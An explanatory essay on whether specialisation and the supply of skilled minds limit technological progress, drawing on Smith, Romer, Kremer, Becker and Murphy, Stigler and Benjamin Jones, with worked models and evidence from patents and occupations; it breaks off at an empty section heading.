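# Specialisation, the supply of skilled minds and the pace of technological progress

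## What is the claim that specialisation and scarce minds set the pace of progress?

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to make and do. According to one family of explanations, its pace depends on the supply of people who can make discoveries. As knowledge accumulates, no single person can master enough of it, so people divide the work of discovery into ever narrower specialities, which take many people to fill. If that is right, the number of capable minds limits how many problems a society can work on at once, and a larger supply, whether from population growth, better schooling or artificial intelligence (AI), would make technology advance faster. Critics mostly accept that minds matter, but think progress is limited more by the time experiments take, the difficulty of getting specialists to work together, institutions, or the demand for new products.

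### Smith's pins and philosophers

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labour, which means splitting work into tasks for different people and combining their outputs. Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor*, an online edition of the chapter with an editor's notes, gives his figures for a pin workshop. Making a pin took about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it and cutting it. The editor says the number eighteen doubtless comes from the French *Encyclopédie* of 1755. Smith had seen ten men share these operations in a small workshop, some of them doing two or three each. They made about twelve pounds of pins a day, at more than 4,000 pins to the pound, which comes to 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty a day and might not make one. The gain was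 therefore at least 240-fold and perhaps 4,800-fold. The range is wide because Smith was guessing at the lone worker's output.

Smith gave three reasons for the gain. First, a worker who repeats one task gets quicker at it. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones a day, one who made them as a sideline could make 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300. Second, a worker who stays at one task loses no time changing tools and places, or dawdling, which Smith thought came with every change. The third reason, which bears most directly on progress, is that people who attend to one simple operation all day are likely to find an easier way of doing it. Smith credited the division of labour with the invention of most labour-saving machines.

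His best-known evidence for this is weak. It is the story of a boy who opened and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who supposedly tied a string to the handle so that he could go and play. Econlib's editor calls the story largely mythical and traces it to a misreading of a 1744 account, in which a boy named Humphry Potter added a catch that raised an engine's speed from 6–10 strokes a minute to 15 or 16. The 1744 account still describes an invention by the person doing the job, but it is a single secondhand case.

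Smith credited some improvements to workmen, some to the makers of machines, and some to "philosophers or men of speculation", a phrase that then included scientists. Their trade was to observe everything, which let them combine the powers of very dissimilar things. As society advances, he added, philosophy becomes a trade like any other and splits into branches. Each philosopher grows more expert in his own branch, and "the quantity of science is considerably increased by it". Smith thus extended his argument from production to discovery. This leaves a difficulty, because the philosophers he praised for joining distant subjects are generalists, and splitting philosophy into branches turns them into specialists.

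### Why an idea differs from a pin

Technology, in this theory, is a stock of ideas, which are instructions for turning raw materials into things people want. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. *Endogenous Technological Change*, by the economist Paul Romer (1990), builds a model of economic growth on this property. Romer contrasts the design for a new product with a person's ability to add. Anyone can copy the design for next to nothing and use it anywhere, but the ability to add is tied to a person, who cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when that person dies.

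Romer's worked example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes.) To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need a second design. Now suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive for the same factory. Two factories would then make 200,000 of the better drives, or 6 million megabytes: twice the inputs for three times the output. Writing A for the ideas, X for the factories and workers, and F for output,

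F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it makes the number of users important. Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Parents used to withhold fluids from children with diarrhoea, and millions of children died of dehydration. The remedy is a solution of salts and sugar in the right proportions, and once someone had found the recipe, it could save any number of children. The cost of finding it did not depend on how many children it would save. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), makes the same point about inventions generally. Suppose an idea takes $1 million of researchers' time to find and is worth $1 to each user. The search loses $900,000 in a market of 100,000 people but repays its cost a hundred times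 over in a market of 100 million.

Any number of people can therefore use an idea, but discovering it takes the time of particular people. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk for a general audience, Jones argues that living standards in the long run depend on the total number of ideas, and therefore on how many people are searching for them. The search also seems to be getting harder. Jones cites estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of research effort, falls by about 5% a year. On those figures, a fixed number of researchers would deliver slower and slower growth.

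### The theory as four claims

People who hold the theory tend to run several claims together, and some of these could be true while others are false. Stated separately, each with the kind of finding that would count against it, they are:

1. Progress requires finer specialisation. Evidence that generalists, or people whose work was broadening, advanced technology as fast as specialists did would count against this.
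2. Finer specialisation requires more people and better coordination. Cases where specialisation deepened in small or badly connected populations would count against it.
3. More skilled people open more lines of innovation, a line being a distinct product, technology or research direction that people can improve separately from others. It would count against this if extra researchers mostly crowded into existing lines and repeated one another's work.
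4. Skilled minds are the limiting input, so adding minds speeds progress. A large addition of research effort that left progress no faster than it would otherwise have been, because something else ran short, would count against this.

*Specialized Innovation Is Easier*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argues that specialisation speeds up progress because specialised products are easier to improve. A truck that only carries ice cream is easier to improve than one that must carry any load over any road in any weather, because the designer knows more about the job and the job varies less. Most improvements to the general truck also help the specialised one, but not the other way round. The post adds that larger cities, larger firms and more global industries have both more specialisation and faster innovation. It acknowledges that each of these patterns has other explanations. For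 example, cities bring chance meetings, and large firms keep more of the gains from what they invent.

Recent evidence on whether work is getting narrower is mixed. *Specialization in a Knowledge Economy* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that during the 1980s and 1990s American firms, especially innovating ones, cut the number of industries they produced in. Small firms came to specialise in innovation and large ones in production. In *The Division of Rationalized Labor* (2025), Michelle Jackson finds that workers across occupations are taking on more varied tasks. A modern wire-drawer, for example, has sixteen listed tasks, including keeping inventory, testing products and repairing equipment. Her finding is harder to reconcile with Smith's picture of the factory than with a theory of discovery, because the variety of a wire-drawer's tasks may be a poor guide to how narrow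 a chemist's work has become.

Population can limit specialisation, because a hundred specialities need at least a hundred people if each person has only one. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, note that sixteenth-century European cities had perhaps a few hundred occupations, while the telephone directory of even a small American city lists thousands of specialised services. They argue that population is not usually what limits specialisation, and give more weight to coordination costs, which are the losses from communicating, contracting, waiting and correcting errors when specialists combine their work. They also think that narrower work adds to knowledge and that growing knowledge in turn leads people to specialise further.

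The science writer Matt Ridley and the economist Bryan Caplan debated on Econlib (2012) how much innovation depends on the number of people and how much on communication between them. Ridley held that communication matters more, and pointed to Athens, Genoa and Holland, small places that led the world. Caplan answered that both matter, since two people joined by Skype would not invent much, and neither would a trillion people in solitary confinement. Ridley accepted this "up to a point". He wrote that ten thousand people are much better than five thousand, but doubted that a billion are better than 500 million. Readers objected that the small places drew migrants and customers from much larger populations. This seems right, and it makes the population of a city or state a poor measure of the number of minds behind its inventions.

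Ricardo Hausmann, an economist writing in Social Europe, argues that cities and countries diversify because the people in them specialise. A town whose dentist is also its lawyer gets less dentistry and less legal work. An anthropologist goes further in Fast Company Middle East, arguing that the possible combinations of people and ideas grow faster than the number of people. For example, ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500.

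The same counting leads to the claim that minds are the limiting input. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on a model by the economist Martin Weitzman, supposes that trying a combination of ideas costs $1 million. A society with ten ideas can then try every pair for $45 million, and soon runs out of things to try. With a thousand ideas, trying every pair would cost about $500 billion, so progress is limited by how many the society can afford to try. This argument assumes that a good share of the combinations are worth trying. It also shows only that research effort is scarce, and research effort includes laboratories and materials as well as people.

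Jones (2026) addresses that gap in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He treats production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole, so growth accelerates only after automation has reached the vast majority of the links. For instance, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This example is a reason not to expect much from machines that do one kind of thinking very well, but it is a weaker objection to the view that thinking is scarce, because the slow link is human thought.

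### Three meanings of "scarce intelligence"

Writers who call intelligence scarce may mean that there are too few people, too few people with rare ability, or too few who get the training and opportunity to use their ability. As a rough illustration, if 1% of a country's 10 million people have the ability to innovate, and 10% of those get the training and opportunity, the country has 10,000 innovators. Doubling the population, the share with the ability, or the share of those who get the training and opportunity would raise that to 20,000.

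In Kremer's model, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, because each person has the same chance of being "lucky or smart enough" to invent something, whatever the size of the population. He did not conclude that populous countries must be the richest. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was rich because it could use technology invented elsewhere. Romer rejected population size as the relevant measure. In his model, growth depends on human capital, the education and experience that people have built up, and a country with too little of it may not grow at all, however many people it has.

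Ridley and Caplan flatly disagreed on Econlib about how much innovation depends on rare ability. Ridley called the lonely genius a myth and said that most innovation consists of small tweaks. He had in mind a man he knew who could mend almost anything but could never pass an exam. Caplan asked him to name the most creative person alive with an IQ under 100. Neither gave data on this point.

Long before, Smith had compared a philosopher with a street porter in Econlib's *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, the next chapter of his book. He thought the two were perhaps very much alike for their first six or eight years, and that habit, custom and education made most of the later difference. On that view, close to 100% of people have the ability, and the 10,000 innovators in the sum above are the 0.1% of the population who got the chance. A count of researchers cannot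 settle which view is right. Denmark had about 8,500 full-time-equivalent researchers per million inhabitants in 2023, up from about 7,070 ten years earlier, according to Statistics Denmark's *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants*. That is under 1% of the population, which could mean that few Danes are able to do research or that few have been trained and hired to do it.

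Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, uses the term "effective population" for the people who have a decent chance of innovating because they have enough food, schooling and contact with other innovators. Opening research to more people in poor countries, and to more women in fields that men dominate, would enlarge this population. But the share of people with a decent chance cannot exceed 100%, so Karnofsky expects that keeping up the pace of progress will eventually take a growing population or something with a similar effect, such as advanced AI.

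AI matters to the argument partly because its supply could grow so fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of total research effort at under 5% a year, and estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. In Romer's terms, a trained AI model is more like the disk-drive design than the ability to add, because it can be copied cheaply and the copies don't have to be trained again. Each running copy still needs computer hardware, which is a rival good, like a factory.

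## Why does dividing labour raise output, and what stops it going further?

Smith thought that the extent of the market, meaning the number of people who can trade or work together, limits the division of labour. It caps how many specialists a place can keep busy. In the Scottish Highlands, he wrote, every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family, and a porter could make a living only in a large town. A village with only two hours of carrying to do each week cannot support a porter.

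### Larger markets and narrower trades

The American economist Allyn Young thought that Smith had identified the right limit but missed the main source of the gain. Smith credited workmen who saw better ways of doing a routine job, whereas *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (Young, 1928) put more weight on machinery. Once people have split a complicated process into simple steps, machines can take over some of them. This method is roundabout, because people must make the tools before they make the product, and it is worthwhile only when output is large. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to fill a factory with special lathes, presses and conveyors to build a hundred cars. Likewise, equipping a factory to make hammers is worthwhile only if people have a great many nails to drive.

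Young thought the size of a market depended on buying power more than on area or population, and people can buy only as much as they produce. If specialisation raises what people produce, it enlarges the market, which makes further specialisation worthwhile. In Young's words, "the division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour". For example, if printing gets cheaper and people buy many more books, printers need more ink. A separate ink works then becomes profitable, and its cheaper ink lowers the cost of printing again. Young listed trades that had grown out of the early printer's workshop, including the making of wood pulp, paper, inks and their ingredients, type metal, type and printing machinery.

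Several things slow this process down. Demand for some goods hardly rises as they get cheaper, and some natural resources are scarce. People must learn new trades and move to new places, and building up capital takes time. Young doubted that even an industrial dictator with foresight could fit half a century's ordinary progress into a few years. He also thought population growth usually still raised output per head, but that markets could grow without it, and even without new scientific discoveries. This weakens any simple link between population size and progress.

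Smith's principle also seems to imply that most industries should be monopolies. If a larger output always allows finer specialisation and lower costs, the biggest firm can undersell its rivals until it has the market to itself. Yet many industries are competitive. Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, addressed this problem by treating a firm as a bundle of functions, such as storing materials, processing them and selling the product. As output rises, some functions get cheaper per unit, while others get more expensive and so limit the firm's growth. While an industry is small, each firm has to perform even the functions that would be cheaper on a large scale, because there is too little work to support a specialist. Once the industry has grown, a separate firm can take over such a function for all of them.

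Stigler inferred that young industries make their own equipment and train their own workers, growing ones hand these jobs to specialists, and declining ones take them back. American makers of cotton machinery roughly followed this course. They began as workshops inside the cotton mills and gradually stopped designing mills and making locomotives and machine tools. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, they branched out into paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators. Across manufacturing more broadly, the share of multi-plant companies with plants at successive stages of production fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937, but Stigler did not consider these data conclusive.

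Stigler's most striking case is the Birmingham gun trade, which employed about 5,800 people in 1861, most of them in a small district around one church. The master gun-maker usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks, sights and triggers from separate makers and passed them through a series of craftsmen who each did one job, such as polishing or engraving. The case is awkward for the view that specialisation speeds up invention. American innovations later revolutionised gun-making, and in a footnote Stigler took this as a sign that Birmingham's system had provided poorly for technical experiments. Perhaps no one in a chain of independent specialists was well placed to redesign the whole gun.

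Stigler nevertheless thought that large economies had an advantage in making progress. A small country could copy the methods American industry was using that year, but would find it much harder to copy the way American industry changed them, because it would lack the specialists who improve materials and products.

### What it costs to combine specialists

Becker and Murphy's model, first published in 1992, weighs the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordinating specialists, which can stop labour being divided further even when the market is large enough. The pin factories of Smith's England, for example, could have merged and divided the work further. Becker and Murphy suggested that they didn't because merging would have cost more than it gained. Similarly, a large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills. They could divide the childhood diseases among themselves,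 but parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors to find out.

In the model, making a product takes a continuum of tasks, which people can split as finely as they like, as they might cut up a line one unit long. The team must complete every task, so its output is only as large as its output on the task where it does worst. A worker has a certain amount of time T for each task and divides it between learning the task (T_h) and doing it (T_w). Output on the task is

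Y = d · H^γ · T_h^θ · T_w, with T_h + T_w = T.

Here H is general knowledge, γ is how strongly it raises output, θ is how strongly learning the particular task raises output, and d is a constant. The best plan is to spend a fraction θ/(1+θ) of the time learning. If θ is 0.5, that means a third of the time learning and two thirds doing. Putting this split into the formula gives

Y = a · H^γ · T^(1+θ),

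where a is another constant. With θ at 0.5, a worker who spends twice as long on a task produces about 2.8 times as much, having both worked longer and become better at it.

Now suppose that n workers share the tasks equally. Each has one unit of time and covers 1/n of the line, so every task gets n units of time instead of one. The team's output is therefore a · H^γ · n^(1+θ). Dividing by the n members gives output per member:

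B = a · H^γ · n^θ.

The workers start out identical, so the whole gain comes from what they learn by specialising. With θ at 0.5, a team four times as large produces twice as much per member. If this gain were the only consideration, everyone in the market would join one team, each with a separate speciality, and only the size of the market would limit the division of labour.

Becker and Murphy then subtract a coordination cost per member, C(n), which rises with the size of the team. In a larger team, members have more reason to shirk, more chances to hold out for a bigger share, and more opportunities to mislead one another or fail to deliver. Net output per member is

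y = a · H^γ · n^θ − C(n).

A team should grow until one more specialist would add as much to each member's costs as to each member's output. Coordination costs then limit the division of labour, unless the market has too few people for the team to reach that size, in which case the size of the market is the limit.

For example, suppose θ is 0.5 and the coordination cost is 0.05n, and write K for the knowledge factor a · H^γ. Then y = K√n − 0.05n, which is highest when √n = 10K. The table shows the best team size for several cases.

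| Case | Team size | Output per member before costs | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, cost 0.05n | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| K = 2, cost 0.05n | 400 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| K = 1, cost 0.025n | 400 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| K = 1, cost 0.05n, only 25 people in the market | 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Doubling the knowledge factor makes it worthwhile to specialise further. A team that stayed at 100 members would net 15 each, but by growing to 400 it would net 20 each. Smith argued that specialisation increases knowledge, and in this model greater knowledge also increases specialisation. Becker and Murphy cite medicine, where probably no more than 15% of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, against more than 75% of American physicians in recent years. They also note that American physicians are much more specialised than Canadian or western European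 ones. All of them can draw on much the same medical science, so the difference between countries must have other causes.

Becker and Murphy then let people invest part of their output in acquiring more knowledge. This alone has diminishing returns, because one person can absorb only so much, but finer specialisation partly offsets them. In the worked example, net output rises with the square of the knowledge factor, and therefore with H^(2γ). If γ is 0.5, growth can continue at a steady rate. If γ is lower, growth eventually stops unless technology improves or coordination costs fall. If γ is higher, the growth rate keeps rising. As long as coordination is the limit, the number of people in the market does not affect these results. However, H is knowledge in people's heads, like the ability to add in Romer's comparison. The model leaves out ideas that anyone can copy, which are a large part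 of the reason to expect more people to speed up progress.

Halving the coordination cost also raises the best team size to 400, even if the population stays the same. A lower coordination cost thus acts like a larger market. Which of the two would help more depends on where a society starts. In a market of 25 people, doubling the population raises net output per member from 3.75 to about 4.6. In a market of a million people who already work in teams of 100, doubling the population only doubles the number of teams, and net output per member stays at 5. Halving the coordination cost there would raise it to 10.

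Prices are one way to coordinate people's work with little effort. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the price system lets people divide their labour and still coordinate their use of resources, although each holds only part of the relevant knowledge. Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society* explains his example of tin. If something disrupts the supply, the price rises, and users economise or look for substitutes without needing to know what happened.

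Becker and Murphy add that people have less reason to acquire specialised knowledge where prices do this job badly. They expected workers in centrally planned economies to be less specialised for that reason, but had no systematic evidence. Prices probably help less within a research project, because a half-finished result seldom has a price.

### Evidence on which limit binds

No country records all the tasks its workers do, so researchers mostly count occupations. Duranton and Jayet (2011), in *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?*, built a model on Smith's point about the porter. A town can't employ a fraction of a specialist, so rare occupations should make up a larger share of jobs in larger cities. They tested this on a 1990 French census sample that covered a quarter of full-time workers, 454 occupations and 360 urban areas. Within each industry, they ranked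 occupations by number of workers. The rarest quarter had a share of jobs about 70% larger in Paris than in the smallest towns, and the gap was wider in manufacturing than in services. The figures are a poor guide to research work because the French list put all university professors, from chemists to literary scholars, in one category.

American cities show a similar pattern, although its exact shape is in dispute. Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn (2012), in *Professional diversity and the productivity of cities*, estimated that the number of occupations in a metropolitan area grows with employment to the power 0.84. This implies that doubling the workforce raises the number of occupations by 79% (their text says about 85%). The count levels off in cities with more than about 150,000 jobs, which they attribute to the official list running out of categories. Yang, Holehouse and colleagues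 (2026), in *Scaling laws for function diversity and specialization*, fitted a different curve to 422 metropolitan areas, in which each doubling of the workforce adds about 89 occupations, whatever the city's size. Youn was an author of both papers. We can't tell from counts based on the official list how much of the levelling off is real, because they don't show how many distinct trades the list groups together.

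On either estimate, the number of occupations grows more slowly than population, so larger cities have more people in each occupation. If market size were the only limit, every newcomer could take up a new speciality. The slower growth fits Becker and Murphy's view that something other than market size usually stops specialisation first, though coarse lists of occupations would produce some of the slowdown anyway. Occupations also grow more slowly than staff within organisations. Yang and colleagues found that the number of occupations in Norwegian companies and American federal agencies grows roughly with the square root of staff numbers, so an organisation with four times the staff has about twice as many occupations.

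The number of managers gives a rough idea of coordination costs. According to *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (2024), the number of managers in 121 American federal agencies rises with the number of employees to the power 0.94, so an agency twice as large has about 1.9 times as many managers. The cost per head in the worked example rises much faster than that. But agencies and industries with a wider mix of occupations tended to have more managers than their size would predict, with a correlation of 0.59 across industries and only 0.20 across agencies. This suggests that coordination costs depend partly on how many kinds of specialist an organisation has, as well as on how many people. A count of managers leaves out the time everyone else spends waiting, explaining and correcting mistakes.

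Comparisons between cities cannot easily separate the two limits because, as Becker and Murphy point out, specialists in a dense city have more customers and also find it easier to work together.

Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, used confidential census records on how many American lawyers in each office specialised in each of 13 fields. To keep the mix of clients as similar as possible, they compared markets that were all small and relatively isolated. Lawyers specialised more in the larger of these markets, as Smith would have expected. Lawyers in fields that mostly involve disputes, such as insurance law, were also more likely to work in firms that covered only their own field when the market was larger, but there was no such difference in fields that mostly involve drawing up agreements, such as corporate law. If clients' needs alone determined which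 fields a firm covers, having more clients of the same kinds would not change its coverage. Garicano and Hubbard concluded that the costs of dealings between lawyers matter too.

American lawyers as a whole became more specialised between 1982 and 1992. The share in general practice fell from 44% to 29%, while the number of lawyers rose by 47%. Nearly all of the fall had happened by 1987, so it did not simply track the profession's growth.

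The most direct evidence on coordination comes from Brazil, where the government extended broadband in stages between 2012 and 2014. Tian (2019), in *Division of Labor and Productivity Advantage of Cities*, compared workplaces in areas with and without the new connections. Where broadband arrived, firms divided their labour more finely, and the effect was larger in big cities and in industries with complex products. Tian estimates that the division of labour within firms accounts for 15% of the productivity advantage of larger Brazilian cities. About half of that arises because the firms with most to gain from specialisation choose to be in large cities. The study is good evidence that a local population can specialise further without first growing, but it does not isolate the effect of coordination, because broadband also helps firms reach more customers.

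Better communication can also lead firms to divide labour less. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, start from the fact that many firms in recent decades had given their staff broader jobs even as communication improved. When communication is poor, a firm may do best to make everyone follow a fixed plan, as on an assembly line. Each worker then knows what the others will do, so narrow jobs cause little trouble. Better communication can make it worthwhile to let workers adapt to what they find, but their changes may then clash. Dessein and Santos quote an account of camera design at Kodak, in which separate groups improved their own parts without telling the others, and the parts no longer fitted together. One remedy is to give each person several related tasks. In their model, the less predictable the work, the broader the jobs should be. Researchers can seldom plan their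 work in detail, which is a reason to expect them to stop dividing it sooner than a factory would.

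## Does growing knowledge force experts to become narrower?

Smith's pin-makers could each have learned the whole trade, and they divided it up only because that was faster. Researchers may have to specialise, because there is more to know than any of them could learn. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing nothing, however much earlier generations have found out. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2009. Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones are different economists.) Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that if he had seen further, it was by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones replied that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a newcomer must learn before they can add to a field.

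Newcomers can respond to growing knowledge by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower range of things, which makes them more dependent on other people. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example of this dependence. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

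Smith thought people gained by narrowing their work, whereas Jones sees narrowness as a drawback. In his account, a broader person would have more ideas, but people settle for less breadth because it has become too hard to acquire.

### Knowledge as a circle

Jones divides research into fields, such as aircraft or drugs, which each rest on several kinds of basic knowledge. Aircraft design, for example, draws on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. He pictures the basic knowledge behind a field as a circle with a circumference of 1. An innovator chooses a field, a starting point on its circle, and a breadth b, which is the length of the arc to learn. The depth D is the amount of knowledge all the way round. Someone who covers a quarter of a circle with a depth of 40 therefore has to learn 10 units. The cost of this education is

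E = (bD)^ε,

where ε sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. Putting an idea into practice takes knowledge from the whole circle, so a team needs 1/b members, rounded up.

Broader people have more ideas, and their income from ideas is proportional to b^m, where m is positive but smaller than ε. This income also rises with the opportunities in the field, and falls as more people crowd into the same speciality and repeat one another's work. Innovators do best to broaden until a little more breadth would add as much to their costs as to their income. Since 1% more breadth raises income by m% and the cost of education by ε%, that point comes where

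m × income from ideas = ε × E.

Education therefore takes the same fraction of income, m/ε, in every field.

People can enter any field, or take an ordinary job that needs no training, so they keep moving until everyone in a generation has the same income after the cost of education. A field with unusually good opportunities attracts more people, and crowding brings its income back down. If education also takes the same fraction of income in every field, everyone spends the same amount on it. That spending buys the same amount of knowledge, bD, which covers less of the circle in a deeper field.

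For example, suppose m is 1, ε is 2, and an ordinary job pays 100 over a lifetime. Innovators then earn 200 from their ideas and spend 100 on education, which buys 10 units of knowledge because 10² is 100. In a field with a depth of 40, those 10 units cover a quarter of the circle, so a team needs four people. In a field with a depth of 60, they cover only a sixth, so a team needs six.

The deeper field also attracts fewer people if its opportunities are no better. If each person's income from ideas is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people in the speciality, the deeper field ends up with about 44% as many people as the shallower one. Having fewer people in the field raises each person's income enough to make up for their narrower expertise.

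Experts become narrower over time only if depth grows faster than the amount they can afford to learn. That amount also grows, because advancing technology raises incomes and lets people afford more education. If incomes in the example double, spending on education doubles to 200, which buys about 14 units. If depth rises from 40 to 50 over the same period, experts cover slightly more of the circle than before. If it doubles to 80, they cover less than a fifth, and a team needs six people instead of four.

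Narrowing slows progress, because each person then has fewer ideas. In Jones's model the steady growth rate of technology is

g = n · (1 − c) / (1 − f + m(k − 1/ε)),

where n is the growth rate of the population, c is how strongly crowding cuts each person's ideas, and f is how strongly existing technology helps people find new ones (or hinders them, if f is negative). The last parameter, k, is how fast depth rises with technology, and experts get narrower when k is above 1/ε. Take c as 0.5, f as 0, m as 1 and ε as 2, with a population growing at 1% a year. If k is 0.5, so that experts keep their breadth, technology grows by 0.5% a year. If k is 1, it grows by 0.33%. This is one possible explanation for falling research productivity, and it does not require good ideas to be running out. Jones assumes that forming a team costs nothing, so coordination costs like those in Becker and Murphy's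 model would be a further loss as teams grew.

### The personbyte

The physicist César Hidalgo makes a simpler version of the argument. *Cesar Hidalgo on personbytes and knowledge networks* (2011), a report of one of his talks, explains the "personbyte", his name for the amount of knowledge one person can hold. Hidalgo argued that knowledge is most useful inside people, and asked whether someone with a bad dental infection would rather have a dentist or a good article on root canal surgery. But he said each person can hold only a little knowledge, so a product that takes 50 personbytes to make needs at least 50 people, and more if they know some of the same things. Larger amounts of knowledge need larger groups, which Hidalgo lists in an abstract for the Fields Institute's *Why Information Grows* as teams, then firms, then networks of firms.

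*When knowledge is the limiting factor* (2018), a programmer's blog post, applies the idea to software. Programmers can break a system that is too complicated for one person into small services, each simple enough for one person to understand. But understanding how the services fit together is also too much for one person, so the work still takes a team.

The personbyte is hard to test because it is more a metaphor than a unit of measurement. Unlike Jones's model, it treats the limit on what one person can know as fixed. If innovators had already reached that limit, growing knowledge would make them narrower without lengthening their training. In Jones's model they can both become narrower and train for longer, so the age at which people start inventing helps to distinguish the two.

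### Evidence from patents

Jones studied 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found that the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 categories of technology.

To measure specialisation, he checked how often inventors who worked alone changed technology class between consecutive patents. They did so a little over half the time, and the rate fell by about 6% a decade between 1975 and 1993. He left out teams because a specialist can move between fields by changing partners, without learning anything new. But lone inventors may have been unusual as teamwork spread. The measure also covers only those who applied for a second patent within three years of the first.

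Because the patent office does not record ages, Jones looked up inventors' names and postcodes on a website that held birth dates from public records. He found matches for 56,281 people, about 7.5% of American inventors. They were not a random sample, because only inventors who had not yet signed over the rights to a patent gave a postcode. Among the 6,541 who first appeared in the records from 1985 onwards, at ages 25 to 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade. This rise is evidence against a fixed limit that everyone has already reached.

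The remaining three findings compare deeper and shallower areas of knowledge at a single point in time. Jones measured depth by counting the patents that each patent cited, the patents those had cited, and so on. Patents with larger citation trees had larger teams, and lone inventors who held such patents were less likely to change field. Team sizes also differed widely between categories. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. As the model predicts, the average age at first invention hardly differed between categories. It was about 29 in 31 of the 36.

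The finding about age is the most surprising of the six and also the least secure. The averages include only people whose first patent came between the ages of 23 and 33, so they can't differ much. A field where many people started at 40 could therefore have much the same average as one where nobody did. Jones reports that other ranges give similar results, but using 25 to 35 raised the overall average from 29.3 to 31.0.

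Several of the trends have other possible explanations. Cheaper communication, for example, would also lead to larger teams of narrower people. Jones's case rests on the combination of longer training and narrower expertise. If there were no more to learn than before, he argues, people who trained for longer should have become broader, but in the patent data they seem to have become narrower. Over a century, Nobel prizewinners' age at their highest degree also rose by about four years, and their age at their prizewinning work by nearly six. A longer queue for permanent research jobs could explain some of this delay, though probably not the narrowing.

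In an earlier version of the paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) derived the six patterns as predictions and tested them on the same kind of patent data. Because the model and the test were presented together, evidence from other sources is a better check on the theory.

### Teams and changes of field in science

Scientists have moved towards teamwork as well. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment can't be the whole reason, because mathematicians need very little of it and the share of their papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Teams also don't seem to have grown mainly because there were more scientists to join them. In science and engineering, a doubling of the number of researchers in a subfield was associated with teams only about 2% larger. Cheaper communication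 and changes in who gets credit as an author remain serious rival explanations.

Larger teams are also indirect evidence of narrower expertise, because they don't show that each member knows less. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* that between 2010 and 2022 teams grew by 37% and papers covered narrower topics, while the breadth of individual researchers barely changed.

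If experts have to learn a great deal before they can contribute, those who change field should be at a disadvantage. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), by Hill, Yin, Benjamin Jones and colleagues, found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields, career stages and funding arrangements, including among researchers who turned to COVID-19, and Hill and colleagues conclude that adapting is becoming more difficult. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought that changes in journals' preferences or in the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals, instead of fields, to measure how far researchers had moved.

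The penalty for changing discipline applies even before a career begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to get in if they were changing discipline. Those who did enrol were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission. Such a recommendation may be a sign that the applicant already knows some of the discipline, but the result also suggests that part of the barrier is a lack of contacts.

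*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that scientists have come to change topic more often, whereas Jones's lone inventors came to switch fields less. A topic can be much smaller than a field, and scientists who work in teams can follow their collaborators into new areas, so this does not refute Jones, but it does make lone inventors a poor guide to how scientists as a whole behave. The most productive scientists switched less than average in the first dozen years of their careers and more than average after that. Perhaps people need to master one subject before they can benefit from branching out, although scientists whose first topic went badly would also have had more reason to leave it.

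### Replacing and compressing old knowledge

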